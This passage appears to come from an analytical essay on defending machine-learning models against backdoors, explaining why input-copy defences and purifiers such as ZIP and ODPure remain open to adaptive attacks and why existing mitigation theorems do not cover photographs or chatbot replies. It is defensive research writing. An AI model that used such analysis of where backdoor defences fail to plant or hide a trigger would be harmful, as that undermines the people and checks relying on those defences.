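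A defender could try to query real photographs instead, but would need a rule connecting their labels to the suspect photograph's label. Addition has such a rule, because $x + y$ always equals $(x + u) + (y - u)$. Nobody has shown how to use the labels of randomly chosen photographs to work out whether another photograph contains a horse. Mirroring the suspect photograph preserves its label, but the mirrored copy depends entirely on the original, so an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to both.

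Purifiers have the same weakness, as the adaptive attack on ZIP showed. ODPure makes 45 different copies of an image, but this doesn't remove the weakness because every copy still depends on the original.

The undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers used to test purifiers were also too inaccurate for the Fourier-heavy theorem. They were at most about 95% accurate, and the theorem allows only one error in 2,304 inputs even for a decision tree of depth three. The theorem also requires labels that depend on the features in a simple way, and there is no evidence that the content of a photograph depends on its pixels that simply.

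A document can be described by yes-or-no features that record which words it contains, as in the Fourier setting, but this description loses word order, and the inputs are far from uniform because words don't occur independently or half the time each. The theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues are for labels that are numbers or yes-or-no answers, whereas most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable replies. Gluch and colleagues allow many valid answers, but their proof that mitigation works covers only tasks that they built from cryptographic tools, and only when the defender trained the model.
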